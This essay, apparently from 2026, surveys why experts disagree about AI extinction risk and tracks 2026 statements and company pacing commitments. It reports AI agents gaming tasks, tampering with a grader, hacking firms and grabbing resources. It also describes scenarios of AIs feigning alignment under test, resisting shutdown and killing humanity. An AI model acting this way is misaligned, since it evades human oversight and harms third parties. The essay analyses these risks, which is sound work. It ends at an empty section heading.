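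The open question is better for finding out what researchers think about without a prompt, because they didn't have to give a number or choose from a list. A list can leave out concerns that researchers have. McClain and colleagues found that 70% of their experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, but the seven concerns they were asked to rate did not include extinction or loss of control.

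The open question doesn't show how researchers regard the worries they leave out. Because respondents name only one main worry, a person who considers extinction a serious second can't be told apart from a person who thinks it is nonsense. Direct questions get a very different response. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Karanam answers the question in the article's title with "our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data allow, because they suggest only that extinction is not most researchers' *main* concern.

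O'Donovan and colleagues complain that probability surveys hide the uncertainty and diversity among researchers. That is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes only the median, but less fair to the surveys themselves, because their full answers show plenty of disagreement.

### Do researchers see AI as normal technology?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the answers that researchers tend to view AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and not as a potential superintelligence. The answers fit this description. Most concern how people and companies use AI, and more researchers named hype than existential risk.

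However, naming an ordinary worry is poor evidence that a researcher expects AI to stay ordinary. When the UCL team asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed and 24% disagreed. Even among those who thought it inevitable, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

The 51% is not strong evidence against the conclusion either, because UCL didn't define AGI or give a date. A researcher could agree that AGI is inevitable while thinking of a useful assistant, or of a machine that nobody will build for 200 years.

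One possible reason why so few researchers put extinction first is that many doubt current AI approaches will lead to AGI. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, got answers from 475 people, about a fifth of them students (AAAI, 2025). O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who believes this may accept that AGI would be dangerous and still feel little urgency about it. But the question covered only one method, so people who doubted that scaling would be enough could still have expected AGI to arrive by another route, perhaps soon.

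These surveys are also getting old. UCL's respondents answered before there were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, and before the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026. Some of the answers now seem dated. One respondent worried that people couldn't see that current AI is "a fancy description of various statistical methods". About 1% worried that progress might stall, the same share that mentioned disempowerment.

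More researchers would probably name loss of control today, but this is a guess, and the average estimate in AI Impacts' surveys fell after ChatGPT came out. Faster progress could also have strengthened other worries, such as unemployment or cyberattacks, and researchers answering an open question that asks for one worry might name one of those instead. The late-2025 panel doesn't show whether loss of control has become a more common answer, because its members were different people and chose three concerns from a list.

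The survey also doesn't isolate the views of people at the leading AI companies. According to Karanam, UCL found no real difference between universities and industry in the share who named existential risk. But "industry" covers any firm whose staff publish AI papers, and very few of those firms build frontier models, so the survey can't show whether researchers like Coxon and Hubinger are unusual among their colleagues.

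UCL found that researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely than the others to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. They also named existential risk or alignment more often. The same people didn't necessarily hold both views, though. Only about 5% named those risks, so the enthusiasm for speed could have come entirely from the other 95%.

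## Why do informed people reach such different estimates?

Estimates of the risk can differ widely even among people who understand the opposing arguments. In 2023, two small groups studied and debated the risk for eight weeks, until each could summarise the other's case well. They still finished with median estimates of 20% and 0.12%. Such gaps can arise because the usual case for a high estimate requires several claims to all be true, so moderate disagreements about each claim multiply.

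### A chain of five claims

The most familiar argument for extinction needs all of these to be true:

1. Superintelligence is feasible soon.
2. It will have goals of its own.
3. Those goals will be hard to align with what people want, and developers will fail to do it.
4. Humans will fail to stop it.
5. The result will be extinction, and not a lesser disaster.

People on both sides have set out the argument in steps like these. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk, lists the premises that Bostrom's version needs, the first being that thinking minds exist. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the case of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose best-known figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI argues that AI progress won't stop at human ability, that a superintelligent AI would very likely pursue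 goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. It expects human extinction if anyone builds one with methods like today's, but thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this.

To get a probability from the chain, a person estimates how likely each claim is if all the earlier ones are true, then multiplies these estimates. Suppose one person gives every claim 90% and another gives each 50%.

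| Claims that hold so far | 90% at each step | 50% at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is feasible soon | 90% | 50% |
| It has its own goals | 81% | 25% |
| Developers fail to align them | 73% | 13% |
| Humans fail to stop it | 66% | 6% |
| Everyone dies | 59% | 3% |

Neither person holds an extreme view about any single claim, and the second may be unsure about all of them. Yet the first thinks extinction is more likely than not, while the second puts the probability at about 3%.

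The estimate also depends on how many steps someone divides the argument into. A person who gives every step a 50% chance ends up at 50% with one step, 3% with five and 0.1% with ten. A low estimate can therefore come from the number of steps as much as from any reason to doubt them.

### Why the product can mislead

The chain describes only one way AI could cause extinction. It leaves out others, such as people using AI to build a biological weapon, which doesn't require the AI to have any goals of its own. Someone who gets 3% from the chain and adds 4% for other routes would put the total risk at about 7%.

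A second common objection is that people treat linked steps as independent. Suppose a woman thinks AI is equally likely to be very dangerous, in which case each of the five claims is 90% likely, or fairly safe, in which case each is 10% likely. Overall, she gives each claim a 50% chance, and multiplying the five gives 3%. But her estimate that all five are true should be about 30%, because they have a 59% chance of all being true if AI is very dangerous. She would be wrong to keep using 50% after the first claim has come true, because that is evidence that AI is dangerous and should raise her probability for the second claim to 82%.

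People can also multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. In the 2023 study, the worried forecasters summarised their position as "non-extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely". If survival needs five successes and each has a 50% chance, humanity has about a 3% chance of surviving. The arithmetic is the same as before, but now someone who is unsure about every step is close to certain of extinction. So people need to settle whether one working safeguard is enough to prevent extinction or one failure is enough to cause it, which they can't do by multiplying probabilities.

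Some sceptics distrust the kind of reasoning used to argue that AI could cause extinction. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), complains of "a chain of abstract reasoning, throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Anyone who agrees with him will give a low estimate without having to identify the weakest assumption.

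### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested whether discussion would bring the two sides together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and involved 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts.

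The organisers rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the subject and had too little time for it because they were also discussing a dozen other questions.

FRI's next study gave them more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023 with eleven "concerned" participants and eleven "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. FRI chose the two groups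 because they disagreed strongly, so the concerned group's 20% estimate does not represent the view of AI experts in general.

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the one in AI Impacts' question because it excludes permanent disempowerment without such a collapse.

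| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. The concerned group's estimate fell by five percentage points, but not entirely because of the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after GPT-4 came out.

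### The search for a decisive question

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, leaving about 95% of the disagreement.

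Even a good crux, a question whose answer would change someone's estimate, may move that estimate by only a few percentage points. For example, a sceptic who starts at 1% might find a question that has a 20% chance of turning out badly. Her estimate would rise to 3.4% if it did and fall to 0.4% if it didn't. The bad result would more than triple her estimate but still leave it far below 20%.

The two groups also differed on which questions would most change their estimates. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI, which dominate public discussion, would not change either group's estimates much.

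### What explained the gap

Both groups thought AI would very probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. They disagreed more about how long AI would take to far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics spread their probability over the whole millennium, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100. A sceptic could therefore put the risk before 2100 at 0.12% and still worry seriously about AI in the long run. Several sceptics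 called their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that went beyond AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

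One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* offered a simple explanation for that last difference. Sceptics can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, while people who expect one need a longer argument to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another reader agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to convince people with a good record of prediction is a bad sign.

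How bad a sign this is depends on how well those people predict AI, and so far they have done poorly. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

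Across all subjects, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and FRI found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their view of the long-term risks. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk deserve less deference than their general reputation suggests, but the same data are no reason to prefer the experts' higher ones.

Superforecasters have since become quite bullish about AI's ability to forecast. Their median forecast in a newer FRI report was that AI would beat top human forecasters on FRI's own test by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several models are already statistically indistinguishable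 from superforecasters. These results are about capability and don't include a newer extinction estimate to compare with the 0.12% and the 20%.

### Will AI keep getting more intelligent?

Pinker and Alexander argued publicly about the first link of the chain in the autumn of 2026. Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but repeated his view that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous. He objects that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can keep rising from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

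Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his case doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and eventually surpass humans. He accepts that progress will level off at some point, but says nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below the human level. He adds that mental abilities tend to rise together in people, in other animals and in successive AI models, so it is meaningful to call one model more intelligent than another.

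Alexander also reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 the two men took part in a dispute over whether larger language models would overcome simple failures, such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and the other side by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies correctly, and in 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

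Language models have clearly advanced beyond elementary reasoning, contrary to the premise that they would stay stuck there. Their progress has also weakened a related argument from Yann LeCun, who has long held that such models can't plan or understand the physical world and are a dead end on the way to human-level AI. Agents that complete hours of software work are hard to reconcile with a strong version of his claim about planning.

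But the point about observation and experiment still holds. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, so even a hard proof is little evidence of how quickly an AI could learn things that require tests on cells, factories or people. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania raises another possibility that the proofs don't rule out, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If so, a machine could be far cleverer than any human without being far more powerful.

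The chain also limits how much the results of 2026 should change a sceptic's estimate. If the person who gave 50% to each claim becomes certain of the first one, her estimate rises from 3% to 6%. It would rise much further only if she also changed her mind about the other four.

### Would it have goals of its own?

LeCun and Pinker both argue that intelligence is separate from the desire to dominate. In their view, humans compete for power because they evolved as a social species with rivals, and engineers have no reason to build such a drive into a machine.

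Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a drive for power has to come from evolution. Developers train AI to complete difficult tasks, and a system that is good at this will work around obstacles. Whatever its final goal, it will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. The system would not need a separate desire for power, because seeking power would help with almost any other goal.

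*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet in May 2026 and by July were hacking other companies. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. They did this without an evolved urge to dominate, so the argument from evolution now looks weaker. The sceptics in FRI's study said that real cases of this kind would change their minds.

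The incidents are weaker evidence for the next part of the argument, because an agent that grabs resources to finish a task may have no goal that outlasts the task, let alone one that requires getting rid of people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a similar division among the AI experts surveyed, between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

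### Could people align it or stop it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect it to transform society but reject treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They argue that new technologies spread slowly because organisations have to change how they work and find out where the technology can be trusted. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on how much access people give it. In their view, a company would try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail on the minor tasks first.

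Yudkowsky and Soares think this kind of testing will fail when it matters most. Developers train a model by rewarding its behaviour, but they cannot choose or read the goals that form inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. If a system is clever enough to know when people are testing it, good behaviour in the tests may only show that it understands what the testers want. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped to write in 2025, an AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, then turns on them.

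The disagreement here is about whether an AI's good behaviour when little is at stake is evidence that it will behave well when everything is at stake. For ordinary machines, this kind of inference works, because a bridge carries a load the same way whether or not it is being inspected. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong as long as AI resembles a bridge in this respect, but much weaker if models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to them.

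The events of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI's agents had enough access to attack other firms before anyone had shown them to be reliable, which counts against the view that companies extend trust carefully. But the attacks led to investigations and public reports, as accidents with other technologies do. The speed at which AI improves in the laboratory is also poor evidence of how fast hospitals, armies and power companies will hand control to it, so better test scores leave that part of the normal-technology argument largely intact.

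According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, Pinker also thinks people could stop a hostile AI because it would rely on chips and electricity that humans supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of that supply themselves. Pinker is right about AI today, but his argument gets weaker as AI takes over running factories and power stations. How soon that happens again depends on how quickly people adopt AI.

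### Could it kill everyone?

In one ending of *AI 2027*, an AI kills everyone. It fills the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, decides in mid-2030 that people are in the way, releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, and sends drones to kill the survivors. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with this passage as an example of what he finds incredible. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for AI to reach the decisive level, three years before the deaths in the story. Pinker notes that this most likely year was only about six weeks away when he wrote.

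Ridiculing one scenario does little to lower the total probability, because any detailed story is unlikely and there may be many others. But FRI's sceptical forecasters shared Pinker's doubts about this step. They thought that killing all humans would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The AI would have to reach people in bunkers, on submarines and in remote settlements. Nothing in 2026 showed that an AI could do this, and hacking a company is a very different task.

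Gary Marcus, one of Pinker's allies in the 2022 dispute, takes a similar view. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI is already doing harm and carries many risks, but tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. His claim covers only the next few years, so it doesn't conflict with a sizeable estimate for the whole century.

People who worry about the risk also disagree about its size. MIRI's researchers expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Alexander, by Pinker's account, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three. Robbins reports that Pinker dismissed Alexander's figures as "moods with decimal points". She also observes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

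## What have tech leaders and prominent scientists said, signed and asked for?

People sign public statements to ask for something, so the statements help show what they want done about AI, which a p(doom) doesn't. Since March 2023, well-known figures in AI have signed four major statements, and many signed one but not another.

| Date | What the signers wanted | Some who signed | Some who didn't |
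|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | At least six months without training any model more powerful than GPT-4 | Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Geoffrey Hinton; the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft |
| May 2023 | Extinction risk from AI treated as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | Yann LeCun |
| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Altman, Amodei, Musk |
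| July 2026 | US support for developing tools to pace automated AI research | Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI | Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign |

Bengio is, like Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Hassabis runs Google DeepMind.

### What each statement asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised the letter of March 2023. Its signers wanted AI companies to use a six-month pause to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation, so a signature isn't proof that someone feared extinction. No major company paused. Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, within four months.

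In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no probability, deadline or policy. Someone who gave extinction a 0.1% chance could have signed it sincerely, since 0.1% of eight billion people is eight million expected deaths. So could the head of a company that intended to keep building AI, which explains how Altman, Amodei and Hassabis came to sign beside scientists who had just asked them to stop. Their signatures are good evidence that they took extinction seriously enough to say so in public, but don't show how fast they wanted to develop AI.

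The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went much further. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The ban would have no end date, so it could be permanent if scientists never agreed. The heads of the leading AI companies, several of whom had signed the sentence on extinction, did not sign this statement.

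Hinton moved in the other direction. In May 2023 he told CNN that he hadn't signed the pause letter because people in China would carry on if people in America stopped. Two years later he signed the call for a ban. His published estimate of the risk doesn't explain the change well, because by December 2024 he was already giving the 10% to 20% that he repeated in August 2026. He may have come to think that stopping was more feasible, or he may have found a ban on superintelligence easier to support than a pause on models not much better than GPT-4.

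### What 1,171 employees signed

The newest of the four statements, *Pacing the Frontier*, was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026. They warned that AI research might soon be automated, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

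The thousand insiders who signed the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require, because the world "may need the option to buy time". They did not ask for a slowdown itself, though news of the statement can give that impression. Someone could sign the statement and still hope that nobody ever uses the tools.

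The personal comments beside the signatures show that people who signed the same statement want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, asks only for preparation in his comment. He signed because the statement makes it common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and he wants AI companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

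The number of signers is also hard to interpret. *Pacing the Frontier* gives no figure for how many employees saw the statement and chose not to sign, so the 1,171 signers can't be expressed as a share of the workforce. But their seniority matters, because a company can't easily dismiss the concern as one that only outsiders have when its own chief scientist has signed.

### Individual estimates

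Some of the same people have put numbers on the risk, or come close to it.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Of what | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Musk | No date given | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | None given |
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | 10 years |
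| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" |

Axios reported the figures for Musk, Amodei and Hubinger. The average of 15% for Hinton, 20% for Musk, 25% for Amodei and 10% for Hubinger is 17.5%, which is not a meaningful estimate of the chance of doom because the figures measure different things. Some refer to extinction and others to outcomes that people might survive. Some cover ten years and others have no time limit. They also mix a best guess with an upper limit ("up to 20%") and a lower limit ("over 10%").

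Ranking people by these figures is just as risky. Hubinger's figure is 10% and Amodei's is 25%, but Hubinger could easily be much more worried than Amodei, who heads his company. Amodei's figure is the chance that things go really badly. If he counts extinction as one way for that to happen, his estimate for extinction alone could be anything up to 25%. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction in the next decade, so the probability he gives to all AI catastrophes, over all time, must be higher than 10%.

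An average would also leave out the people who see little danger, because they seldom give a percentage and journalists have less reason to repeat it if they do. LeCun, for example, has called human extinction from AI less likely than other disasters, which can't be averaged with percentages.

Amodei (2026) also objects to treating such numbers as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and how well societies govern them, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". On this view, his 25% was partly a forecast of human behaviour, and it should fall if companies become more careful, even if the technology is as dangerous as he thought.

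The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely and is much more pessimistic than Amodei, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good practice can make the risk small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He disagrees with Amodei about superintelligence, where nobody knows from experience what good practice would achieve.

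### A resignation and an essay

On 6 September 2026, about two days before the public argument began, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how AI was speeding up the company's own research. OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but added that rapid recursive self-improvement was not necessarily an outcome the company should pursue.

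Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was in the news by 9 September. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, criticised both companies. According to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), he said Anthropic believed it was the only responsible AI company and was therefore racing to reach superintelligence first.

Hubinger then backed him publicly. He gave his estimate of over 10%, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

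Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September. In his own statement, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". Chivers also quotes his view that there is now a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano was confident that people would lose control if alignment does not improve, but he was much less definite about deaths and referred to most people rather than everyone. Reports that grouped him with Hubinger as predicting extinction obscured these distinctions.

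According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, took the opposite side on 10 September. Amodei published his essay two days later, so Huang was not replying to it, although people often present the two as an exchange. Huang had already told reporters in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this.

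Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on Saturday 12 September. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported Altman's and Musk's endorsements the same day. Parekh reports that Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also agreed.

Of these two endorsements, which Grech (2026) quotes in *Dario Is Right*, only Altman's included a commitment. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Anyone could later check whether he had kept that promise. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right".

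President Trump rejected the idea. According to Grech, he said during a visit to Ireland that pacing would give China an advantage. On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei (2026), who now wants to slow down, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about how AI goes wrong. He believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk,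 if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

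Neither reason is about extinction. The second is easier to test than most warnings about AI, because people will be able to see by September 2027 whether agents have become that capable. If they haven't, that would count against his sense of how quickly the danger is growing, but not against his view that the danger is real.

Amodei signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, when he thought a pause was pointless. Three years later he wanted to go slower, mostly because he thought the danger was closer and the extra time would be useful. The pace someone favors depends on how soon they expect the danger and what they think a delay would achieve, so it can change a lot without any change in whether they believe AI could kill everyone.

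His plan has three parts:

- *Embedded evaluators*. Each frontier company gives an outside team continuing access like that of its employees. The team checks safety practices, reports incidents and examines how models are trained as well as how they turn out. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
- *Coordination among democracies*. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
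- *Global coordination*. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic could do only the first of these on its own. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise about pace, but they don't slow anything down by themselves, and in September no company had made a specific promise of that kind.

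Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and evaluators confirm that they have. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published a week after the employees' statement, defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are first developed. This definition makes it easier to check whether a government is pacing AI, because the test depends on dates rather than on a judgment about whether companies took "adequate" time.

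### What the companies did next

On 29 September, the heads of the largest AI companies met Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, names six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and it left enforcement to the companies. Basu describes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

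The accord included Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators but not his proposal to slow down, so Huang could sign it as comfortably as Amodei could. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the solution and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Anthropic acted first on evaluators, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Three weeks later, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, with help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish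 its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased with the choice of partners and thought the programme plausibly met OpenAI's obligations under the White House accord. He did not think it met Altman's pledge of 12 September, which set a harder standard than the accord and which OpenAI's announcement didn't mention.

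Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November. On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay and, for the first time, gave a figure for how much his company would slow down. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. He also disclosed that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let the company move more staff to security and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

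Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of what Anthropic gave up, but the delay matters less for safety, because AI capabilities still advance if another company reaches the same point first.

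The waiting period drew more criticism, partly because Amodei had recommended a much longer one in the same essay. He wants the law to require all frontier companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that AI needs six more generations of Claude to get beyond Anthropic's control. Six 14-day waits would then delay this by a total of 84 days.

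On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to roughly 12 to 18 months. That is within the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk, so his legal proposal roughly matches his own argument, but Anthropic's voluntary waits fall far short of it. Six generations is a guess, and even 84 days may overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step that Anthropic may extend. Because of rivalry between companies and countries, he hasn't promised to match the longer period while competitors are free to ignore it.

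Amodei also rejects a pause in his second essay, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but he doesn't specify what evidence would convince it.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

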